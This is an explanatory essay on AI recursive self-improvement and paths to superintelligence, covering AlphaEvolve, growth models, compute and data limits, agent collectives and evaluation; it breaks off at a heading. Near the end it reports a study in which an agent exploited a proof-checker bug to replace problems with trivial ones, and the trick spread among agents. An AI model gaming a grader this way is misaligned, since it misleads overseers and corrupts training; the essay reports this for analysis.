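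These figures are from July and probably out of date. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a successor that Google describes as more dexterous and reliable. It would have to be far better than its predecessor to do anything a person can. That standard includes dressing a toddler, repairing a boiler in a cramped cupboard, cooking in a stranger's kitchen and sealing a ziplock bag almost every time, as most adults can. The Next Web judged in July that robots were still far from ready for the home, and Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal.

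Rao also said that people adjust after one or two mistakes, whereas robots learn far less efficiently. Gemini's leads see the same weakness in data efficiency in language models, but it does more harm in robotics because there is much less data. Better simulators could supply more practice if their physics is accurate enough. None of this is clear evidence against Brin's guess about transformers, since Omni and V-JEPA 2 are both built from them. But if he meant the wider definition of AGI, his guess still depends on abilities that robots have only begun to show.

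## AI that improves AI

Brin's definition of AGI requires AI to be able to improve itself, which it can do without a physical body. When he talked at AGI House about using tools to build tools, his examples, according to Yara's account, were AI that monitors training runs and AI that generates training data. Both kinds of work happen entirely on a company's computers.

Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. A chip can fail at any hour, or the model's error can jump when it should be falling. Someone then has to notice, find the cause and restart from a saved copy of the model. An agent that does this overnight spares an engineer the work and saves a good deal of chip time, but it does not change the model's design or training data.

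An AI model can change what the next model learns by generating its training data. It can write thousands of programming problems and try each one many times. An ordinary program then runs the answers and discards those that fail. The next model trains on the answers that worked, much as AlphaProof trained on proofs that Lean had checked. If an agent also writes the checking program, later models can benefit from that program too.

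About ten minutes earlier, someone had asked Brin how people could keep up with the models, and he admitted that he was never sure how much to ask of them. In the CEOInterviews.AI transcript, his examples range from debugging a chunk of code, through "write me a better neural net training algorithm", to "why don't you just do something useful". With the last request, the AI decides what needs improving, a decision that a person asking for a bug fix has already made. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is over how far the laboratories have moved from narrow requests to broad ones.

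### Good's argument and three kinds of loop

The idea of self-improving machines is much older than language models. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

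The argument only requires a machine that is better than people at AI research, not at everything. Genewein and colleagues add that it need not even be better at research, because a company could run many copies of an AI that was as good as its human researchers, and run them faster than people can think. But Good was too quick to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each new machine is a better designer than the last, but it also has a harder job because its predecessors have already made the easier improvements.

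Genewein and colleagues use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for AI that helps with its own research and development, which produces better AI that can help more. "Self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, so one model may help build a different one, and people may do much of the work in between. Genewein and colleagues describe three forms of RSI and compare each with a way human abilities have grown.

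Genetic RSI improves the code and designs of AI systems, including their network architecture, training algorithms and chips. It is analogous to biological evolution, which changes people very slowly. An AI can edit its own code in minutes, so genetic RSI may matter much more for AI than evolution has for people in recent history.

Memetic RSI works through data, as human culture does. A proof, a software tool or a worked solution can save effort for any system that uses it later, and developers can train the next model on it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, became superhuman this way, by playing against itself and learning from the games while its basic design stayed the same.

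Cooperative RSI comes from division of labour. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Specialised agents might do the same work with less computing power, leaving more for additional agents and further specialities. Cooperative RSI is the most speculative of the three, because today's groups of agents are usually copies of one general model with different instructions and gain mostly from working in parallel.

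Brin's training data example is memetic recursive self-improvement (RSI), and his example of a better training algorithm would be genetic RSI. Having AI monitor training runs fits neither category well, but it gives researchers more time to work on both.

### What AlphaEvolve improved

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented example of genetic RSI. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve gives a Gemini model some earlier versions with their scores and prompts it to generate edits. It runs each edited program, stores the promising ones and repeats the process, often thousands of times. It used two versions of Gemini, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas.

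One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are wasted. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing which machine should take each job. Google reported that the formula had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

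AlphaEvolve also sped up Gemini's own training. Models spend much of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and the chips do this in blocks whose best size is hard to guess. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the block sizes, which made an important piece of the multiplication code 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Google said such work had previously taken engineers months and now took days. In a separate test, AlphaEvolve made a piece of code used for attention up to 32.5% faster. It also simplified a circuit for a future Google chip.

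This was a complete loop, since a Gemini model had helped speed up the training of later ones, but it was weak. The 23% gain would shrink to 1% if the improved code accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. Ten more savings of 1% would shorten training by less than 10% in total. The AlphaEvolve researchers called the gains moderate and said the feedback took months.

AlphaEvolve accepts a change when it scores better on a test. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version will do better. Genewein and colleagues note that the machine would need complete knowledge of itself and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. Testing can't guarantee that a new version will do better, but it works on real software whenever someone can write a good test.

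### Google after June

In October, Brin said Google had started on the treadmill of self-improvement, during a round-table discussion about the making of Gemini 4 Argon that Business Insider covered on 15 October. According to ITHome's summary, he cited the Flash models released before Gemini 4 as evidence. A fuller Chinese account, 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), also reports him saying that researchers and models were now building the next version together. He said Google would be several models further on by the time people watched the video.

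Vihan Jain, who leads the work on RSI for Gemini, wrote on X that you know the flywheel has shifted gear when the people who do post-training, the later stages of training, ask for an allowance of Argon instead of raw chips. Argon also runs on chips, so they were still asking for computing power, but they now wanted some of it as a model that could help with their work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, sounds more modest. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to 凤凰网, Google wrote that agents now produce most of its production code and fix bugs, but a person must still review every change before it goes in.

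The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the safety report. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. However, about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

Agents can write most of the code without speeding up research much. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a researcher's week and that agents make it ten times faster. The week's work then takes 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week, so the researcher gets through about 1.6 times as much. Even if coding took no time, the gain could not exceed 1.7 times unless AI also sped up the other 60%, such as choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. The gain is also smaller if someone has to guide the agent repeatedly, because coding is then less than ten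 times faster.

In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, gave the loop more credit. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that advances in RSI had driven the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not say the loop could run on its own, and he said people would continue to oversee it.

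His statement is hard to reconcile with the safety report but does not directly contradict it. The report covered Argon, and AI may have contributed more to the models that followed. Frequent releases are also a poor measure of progress, because a company can turn one advance into several products of different sizes and prices. The two statements also had different purposes. A company writes a safety report to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and it has reasons not to find that it has. An executive giving an interview during a race with OpenAI and Anthropic has reasons to describe rapid progress. The figure of 88% is more informative than either statement, and it suggests that people were still directing most of the work in September.

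### What outside researchers have measured

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research and development. If that is right, AI had already sped up Anthropic's progress by half or more. But the interval is wide, and AI's contribution is hard to separate from the effects of more staff and more chips.

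*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research institute Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new training method by themselves. The agents had to find a technique that improved a model as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper on that method. They spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

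These results are compatible because an agent can save a researcher many hours on coding and monitoring without being able to produce the central idea. Epoch's test used only one human invention, presumably one that its inventors thought worth publishing, so the 15% result is weak evidence of how agents compare with researchers on a typical day. It is better evidence that the agents of October 2026 could not yet take over all of AI research.

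### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Good's argument leaves out how quickly AI research gets harder. A standard model from the economics of growth includes this. Let *A* be the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how much useful work the company gets from a fixed set of chips. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers of the same ability. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of *A* is then

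(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder research becomes as the software improves.

As long as people do the research, *R* depends mainly on how many researchers the company can hire. If AI does all of it, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing *R* with *A* in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

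Suppose β is 1 and λ is 1.2. When *A* doubles, the additional AI researchers multiply the speed of progress by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2. Progress becomes about 15% faster, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.8, the additional researchers multiply the speed by only 1.74, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

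These small differences add up. Genewein and colleagues report that AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, or doubled in efficiency every 7.6 months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If the loop started at that speed, they would take the following times.

| λ (with β = 1) | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
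| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 2.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 0.8 | 7.6 months | 26 months | 12.7 years |

When λ is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than five years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, discussed it in connection with self-improving AI in 1985. Nothing physical can grow infinitely, so the formula must fail before then. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up and then levels off as it meets obstacles, but they say nobody knows where the levelling off would begin.

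A loop that slows down can still matter a great deal. If β were 1 and a fixed number of human researchers worked without help from AI, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. With λ at 0.8, doubling times would grow much more slowly, though progress would still not be an explosion.

Economists usually assume that λ is below 1, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Growth can still accelerate if the difficulty of research rises slowly enough. A λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 have the same difference as a λ of 1.2 and a β of 1, so the doubling times shrink in the same way.

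### Estimates of the returns to research

The loop accelerates only when λ is greater than β, so researchers often estimate the ratio λ/β. This ratio is roughly how many times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Computer chips are a useful comparison. Research on them became much harder, but the results grew much faster than the difficulty. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculated that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of researchers had therefore doubled only about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years, or more than 20 times in all. That is around five doublings in transistors for each doubling in researchers.

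Chips did not cause an explosion, because the number of people designing them did not grow along with the number of transistors. For the US economy, the same paper's estimates imply a ratio of about a third. Returns to research vary greatly between fields, so neither figure is strong evidence about AI software.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimated the ratio for AI software once AI has fully automated AI research. Their median was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The loop would fade quickly if the ratio were near the bottom of that range and accelerate dramatically if it were near the top. They also assumed that the ratio would fall as software approached its limits. They thought the loop had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more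 than ten years into one. In 2026 Davidson and colleagues published a further model, which Genewein and colleagues recommend for its account of the economic conditions under which automated AI research would cause explosive growth.

The range is so wide partly because it is hard to tell how much of AI's past progress came from more researchers, more chips or better software, since all three increased together. Nearly all of those researchers were also human, and AI researchers might run into diminishing returns earlier or later than humans did.

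### Delays, bottlenecks and shared ideas

The growth model assumes that better software helps research immediately and in full. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. His central quantity is similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the number of people each patient infects. He defines it as

*R*_AI = χ*a* / σ

where *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that gets through the development process, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If *R*_AI is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. If it is below 1, the effect dies away. In the simple growth model, χ*a* equals λ and σ equals β, so *R*_AI is the ratio that Davidson and Houlden estimated.

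Splitting the gain into *a* and χ helps show how Google's human review affects the loop. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and σ is 1. If 60% of the possible gain survives, *R*_AI is 0.9 and the effect of each improvement fades, but if 80% survives, *R*_AI is 1.2 and the effect grows. A company could raise the share from 60% to 80% by testing and approving its agents' work more efficiently, without using a more capable model. Burtsev stresses that people can remain involved throughout, as long as they do not hold up too much of the work. He adds that χ may fall as the agents produce more, since reviewers and secure computers have limited capacity.

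Delay also limits the speed of the loop. An improvement helps only once researchers are using a new model that includes it. If this takes six months and *R*_AI is 1.2, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, however many chips the company buys. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or raise *R*_AI. Four releases in five weeks would be evidence of a short cycle only if each model had helped to build the next, and Google has not said that this happened.

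Burtsev also shows how a loop could start and then stop. In his main example, capability *x* starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1 without a new research paradigm, and the difficulty of research is σ = 2/(1 − *x*). He illustratively places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If the realised gain χ*a* stayed at 5, *R*_AI would be 2.5 at the start, 1.25 at AGI and 0.5 at superintelligence. The loop would stop amplifying itself at 0.6, after AGI but well before superintelligence. Progress would continue past that point, but without self-amplification unless a new paradigm raised the limit.

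Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 for their own improvements, which is too low to sustain a loop alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared software or people changing jobs, the combined number is 1.1. The industry would then have a self-amplifying loop that no single company had, and measurements taken inside Google or Anthropic could miss it.

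A company can speed up by hiring more people and buying more chips, so rapid progress does not prove that *R*_AI is above 1. Slow progress does not prove that it is below 1 either, because a loop that has only just crossed the threshold grows too slowly to notice. METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving twice as fast is therefore strong evidence that AI helps research, but much weaker evidence that the help will keep increasing by itself.

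### Whether computing power breaks the loop

A common objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers would soon have more ideas than they could test. Genewein and colleagues accept that even very fast digital researchers would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. They add that no one can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit.

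The growth model can include this objection. If research effort depends equally on the number of AI researchers, *A*, and the computing power for experiments, *C*, then *R* = √(*A* × *C*). With *C* fixed, *R* grows only with the square root of *A*, so the loop accelerates only if λ/2 is greater than β. With a λ of 1.2 and a β of 1, the loop no longer accelerates, and each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the one before. It would still accelerate if λ/β were near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

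One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new algorithm trains a model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. The effective computing power for experiments is then *A* × *C*, so *R* = √(*A* × *A* × *C*), or *A*√*C*. Research effort is again proportional to *A*, so the objection no longer applies.

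This reply works only if small experiments are enough. Some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so laboratories have to test them at close to full size. If the largest models keep growing, the savings go into larger experiments and the number of experiments stays the same. Whitfill and Wu tested both possibilities in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Researchers could largely substitute for computing power in their basic analysis, but hardly at all in a second analysis that accounted for the growing size of the leading models. With data from only four companies, Whitfill and Wu could not determine which analysis was right.

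AI researchers might also learn more from each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and choosing better questions. If only one experiment in five now teaches researchers anything useful, perfect judgement could make research five times as productive on the same chips. But that gain could happen only once, so it could not keep a loop going indefinitely.

Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This supports the expectation that the loop will continue, but it does not settle the objection, which concerns what would happen if software improved much faster than the supply of chips. That has not yet happened at any laboratory, and AI companies were adding chips rapidly over the same period.

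### When people expect the loop to start

In October 2026 Gladstone AI published interviews with researchers, most of them from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. 凤凰网 reports that most interviewees expected RSI to begin within three to 12 months, or between January and October 2027. Mowshowitz wrote in November that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts full RSI less than a year away. OpenAI had announced a year earlier that it was aiming for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

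The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasts of this kind rely too heavily on benchmarks. They often use a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

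Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A benchmark task usually comes with clear instructions and an automatic score, while real research involves vague goals, old code and colleagues who know things they never wrote down. His comparison is a good reason to distrust dates predicted by extending a benchmark curve. It is a weaker objection to METR's study of Anthropic, which looked at how fast the company's models had improved.

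Benchmarks may also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A test stops being informative once models can solve nearly all of it, and writing and checking tasks that would take a person weeks to complete requires a lot of expert time.

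The forecasts are difficult to compare because people mean different things by the start of RSI. Brin was talking about researchers and models working together, which Google was already doing in October. Genewein and colleagues also think weak loops are probably operating, and they include automatic methods for designing networks and tuning their settings, some of which are older than ChatGPT. The researchers whom Gladstone AI interviewed must have meant something more advanced, since they placed the start in the future. In Burtsev's model, the change that matters is *R*_AI rising above 1, which isn't tied to a particular level of ability and might go unnoticed for some time.

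A company could look for that change by having some teams use an older model for a few months and comparing their progress with that of teams using the newest one. Repeating the comparison over several generations would show whether each new model added more to research than the last. The experiment would slow down part of the company's own research, a serious disadvantage in a race, and Google has published nothing of the kind. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether Brin's treadmill is speeding up or will eventually slow down.

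## Other routes from AGI to superintelligence and what could block them

AI could pass human level even if self-improvement fades. In June 2026, days after AGI House published Brin's talk, Genewein and 13 colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published *From AGI to ASI*, which they have since revised to include results from the autumn. *From AGI to ASI* examines how AI might keep improving once it matches people, a technical question that nobody asked Brin. The paper runs to about 60 pages and must have taken a long time to write, so some of Brin's colleagues were probably working on an answer when he spoke.

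They would count a system as superintelligent only if it could beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in about a tenth of the time. The limits on time and technology matter because without them, the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

The paper describes four routes to this level: more computing power, data and larger models; new technical paradigms; large groups of agents; and recursive self-improvement. Progress on one route can help with the others. For example, cheaper computing power makes it possible to run more agents, and those agents could look for a new paradigm.

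Genewein and colleagues give no date for superintelligence. They think, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass through it fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. AI would stop exactly at human level only if several obstacles proved insurmountable at once. They say superintelligence within a decade or two is hard to dismiss. They admit that all of this depends on a large assumption, that developers will have made such systems safe enough to use. They also caution that superintelligence would not be all-powerful. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, a newsletter commentary, questions whether Genewein and colleagues are really so modest, given what Hassabis expects from advanced AI.

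Genewein returned to the subject on 19 November in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. Google DeepMind launched the institute in September to debate AGI and its consequences, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Genewein keeps the four routes in the essay and writes that the period beyond AGI is becoming a subject for experiments and governance instead of philosophical speculation. Koumpouras (2026) covered the essay in a Greek news item, *Google Deepmind*, under a headline announcing that AI will soon cross a critical threshold. The June paper doesn't support such a firm forecast, since Genewein and colleagues say nobody can reliably predict how fast AI will improve or where it will level off.

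### Ten times as much computing power every year

Forecasts are easiest for the first route, because researchers have records of how computing power has grown. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product, 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, is the yearly growth in effective compute, which they round down to 10.

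At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. A company that can run one copy of a model today could, after ten years, run more copies than there are people on Earth. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Some recent estimates suggest that algorithms are improving sixfold a year, and spending might stop growing.

| Assumption | Growth per year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
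|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded estimate | 10 times | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 times | 11,000 times | 33 trillion times |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 91 times | 3.4 million times |

Spending growth is the hardest of the three trends to sustain. If companies spent $500 billion on AI hardware this year and that amount grew 2.5-fold each year, they would be spending about $7.8 trillion a year after three years and $122 trillion after six, which is roughly the output of today's world economy. The ten-year figure is better as an illustration of compound growth than as a forecast, and even the three-year figure requires an extraordinary amount of money. But the last row of the table assumes no growth in spending and still shows a very large increase.

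More computing power does not bring a proportional increase in ability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing power used to train it. If *L* is the error and *C* the computing power, their result was roughly

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power then reduces the error by 11%, and a thousand times reduces it by 29%. Even ten billion times would reduce it by only 68%, if the pattern held that far. The pattern probably would not hold, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is.

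A small fall in error can still make a big difference to what a model can do. Suppose a model has to multiply two numbers, the answer has ten digits, and one wrong digit makes it useless. If the model gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. That rises to 35% at 90% per digit, and to 90% at 99% per digit, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden jump in test scores. Genewein and colleagues note that some of the apparent jumps in AI ability may come from this kind of scoring. They leave open whether ability will grow linearly or exponentially as effective compute grows exponentially.

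Chess shows why computing power isn't enough without good ideas. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every possibility would need 35 times the computing power to look one move further ahead. A thousand times as much would not quite let it look two moves further. Real chess programs are far stronger because they ignore most continuations, and their designers had to find ways for them to judge which to ignore. Genewein and colleagues expect general AI to need similar advances, since today's models stop improving fairly quickly when given more time to think about a question.

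### Why new paradigms are hard to forecast

Nobody has a comparable record of new paradigms. Designs that changed the field, such as the transformer, are too few to establish a trend. New paradigms are also hard to predict in principle, because anyone who could describe the next one well enough to predict its effects would already have done much of the work of inventing it.

Genewein and colleagues mention networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do, analogue chips, and models that learn by reinforcement from the start instead of by predicting text. Any of these might use far less data or energy than a transformer. The effects of a success would be hard to predict because it would change the other forecasts too. For instance, a model that learned as efficiently as a child would make the shortage of text irrelevant.

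A better design might also go unrecognised. Its advantages may appear only in large models, which are expensive to train, and it may run inefficiently on today's chips and software, which suit transformers. Suppose a new design needed a tenth as much computation as a transformer but used the chips only 5% as efficiently. It would cost twice as much to train, and a laboratory could reasonably drop it.

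AI may not need a dramatic change, however. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements. Others think something important is missing. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals of Gemini says that today's models still can't truly innovate, and Richard Sutton, who holds a similar view, has founded Oak Labs to work on the problem. Their agreement is notable because Vinyals helps build the models Sutton criticises, but neither has shown what is missing.

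### Many agents working as one organisation

A company with human-level AI might be able to reach superintelligence without a smarter model, by organising millions of copies of the one it has. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that no single employee could design alone, and a large enough organisation of AI agents might outdo any human organisation in the same way.

Agents have some advantages over employees. A company can train one specialist agent and then copy it ten thousand times, along with its memories. One copy can pass on what it learns to all the others. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Agents could also coordinate through markets, with prices directing them to the most valuable work.

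*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI itself may arrive this way, as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. The paper points out that major transitions in the history of life, such as the move from single cells to bodies, were highly social. If this is right, a collective could reach human-level generality before any single model does, and AGI would not be the clear starting point that the four routes assume.

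The most striking evidence in 2026 came from mathematics. In September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. The paper's standard for superintelligence is 10,000 experts working for ten years, or 100,000 years of work, and it covers virtually every field. The comparison is rough because an agent can do much more than a person in an hour at some tasks and much less at others, but it suggests that one proof, even of a famous problem, is far from that standard.

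There is some doubt about how much the agents found by themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people had already chosen which approach to try, one of the hardest decisions.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how a smaller team, dozens of agents directed by the company's staff, turned the classification of finite simple groups into a proof that a computer can check. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the translation took the agents 24 days. Work like this divides well because agents can translate different lemmas at the same time. In both projects, a computer could also reject bad steps, so one agent's mistake did not have to mislead the rest.

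Other work divides less well. If a fraction *s* of a project has to happen in sequence and *n* agents share the rest perfectly, they finish it faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

With *s* at 5%, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one, and 10,000 agents are just under 20 times as fast. No number of agents could be more than 20 times as fast.

Communication also uses computing power. If each of 10,000 agents reads a 100-word update from every other agent, together they read about 10 billion words. If they are split into 100 equal teams, with agents reading only their teammates' updates and team leaders exchanging summaries, the total falls to about 100 million. But a team's summary may leave out a detail that another team needs. Human organisations face the same trade-off. Agents read faster than people and can manage with fewer summaries, but the extra reading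 takes more computing power.

Genewein and colleagues leave the main questions about collectives open. They do not know which tasks a group can handle more intelligently than its members, or when a company would do better to use its computing power for a larger model. They also do not know whether copies of one model can gain from working together as people with different skills do. Ten thousand copies can explore ten thousand variations of an idea, but they may all share the same blind spot.

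### Scarce training data

More computing power helps only if there is enough data to train on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the best results when model size and training data grow together. The computation in a training run grows with the product of the two, so four times the computation calls for about twice the data. The computation used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold each year, so by this rule the data they need doubles each year. The amount people write does not grow that fast, and in 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest models would be using all suitable public text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

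Models can generate as much text as anyone wants, but training on it carelessly makes the next model worse. Rare words and facts disappear first. If a phrase is expected to appear once in a set of model-written text, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all, and a model trained on that set may never use it. Over several generations, the text becomes narrower and less accurate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this collapse in 2024. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that developers can avoid it by adding model-written text to the original human text instead of replacing the human text.

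Developers also get better results if they keep only text that passes a check, as AlphaProof's developers did. Simulated worlds and agents' own experience can supply more training data. Artificial tasks already account for much of the computing power used in training, so the shortage of human text has not stopped progress so far. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data may slow AI down without blocking it. Their argument is weaker for subjects without easy checks, such as history, because a model cannot produce a new fact about the past through more reasoning alone.

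### Money, chips and electricity

Even a company with unlimited training data would have to pay for chips, power stations and data centres. Chips also sit idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips, and this idle time grows as more chips work on one model. Genewein and colleagues mention data centres in orbit as a way round some limits on land and energy, but warn that these could damage the ozone layer and set off chains of collisions between satellites.

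They see two ways AI development could keep funding itself. Companies could earn enough from existing models to finance larger ones, or research could reduce the cost of each gain in ability. The obstacle could stop progress that came only from building larger models, but it would matter much less if most progress came from better algorithms.

Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 24/7 Wall St., December 2026). Reuters reported worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Local opposition to data centres has also grown. On 3 November, American voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted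 (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, November 2026).

None of this shows that spending has peaked, since share prices reflect what investors expect and a company that loses one site may build at another. But growth of 2.5 times a year requires investors to commit much more money each year, so that growth could end well before electricity runs short.

### Grading work that people cannot do

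Developers improve a model by measuring its performance. Genewein and colleagues ask what happens when no person can judge the model's answers, which they call the evaluation problem. Tests already become too easy quickly. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI (September 2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

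An automatic grader that rarely makes mistakes can also become useless when correct answers are even rarer. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer but passes one in a thousand wrong ones. If agents submit 10,000 answers to a very hard question and only one is correct, the grader accepts that one and about ten wrong ones. Training on the accepted answers would mostly teach the next model to fool the grader.

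Something like this happened in a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues describe. Agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents told the others that this was cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters.

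One solution is to have AI set the tests. Chess programs are far better than any person, but people can still rank them by having them play each other. Similarly, one model could invent problems for another to solve. But it is hard to make such tests general, since a program's chess ranking doesn't measure its skill in medicine. Developers could instead give AI an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, but it might take years to find out whether an idea was right, and training requires feedback much sooner. Genewein and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved. It threatens self-improvement in particular, because without a way to distinguish better models from worse ones, the process may stall or produce worse models.

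### Whether models can form new concepts

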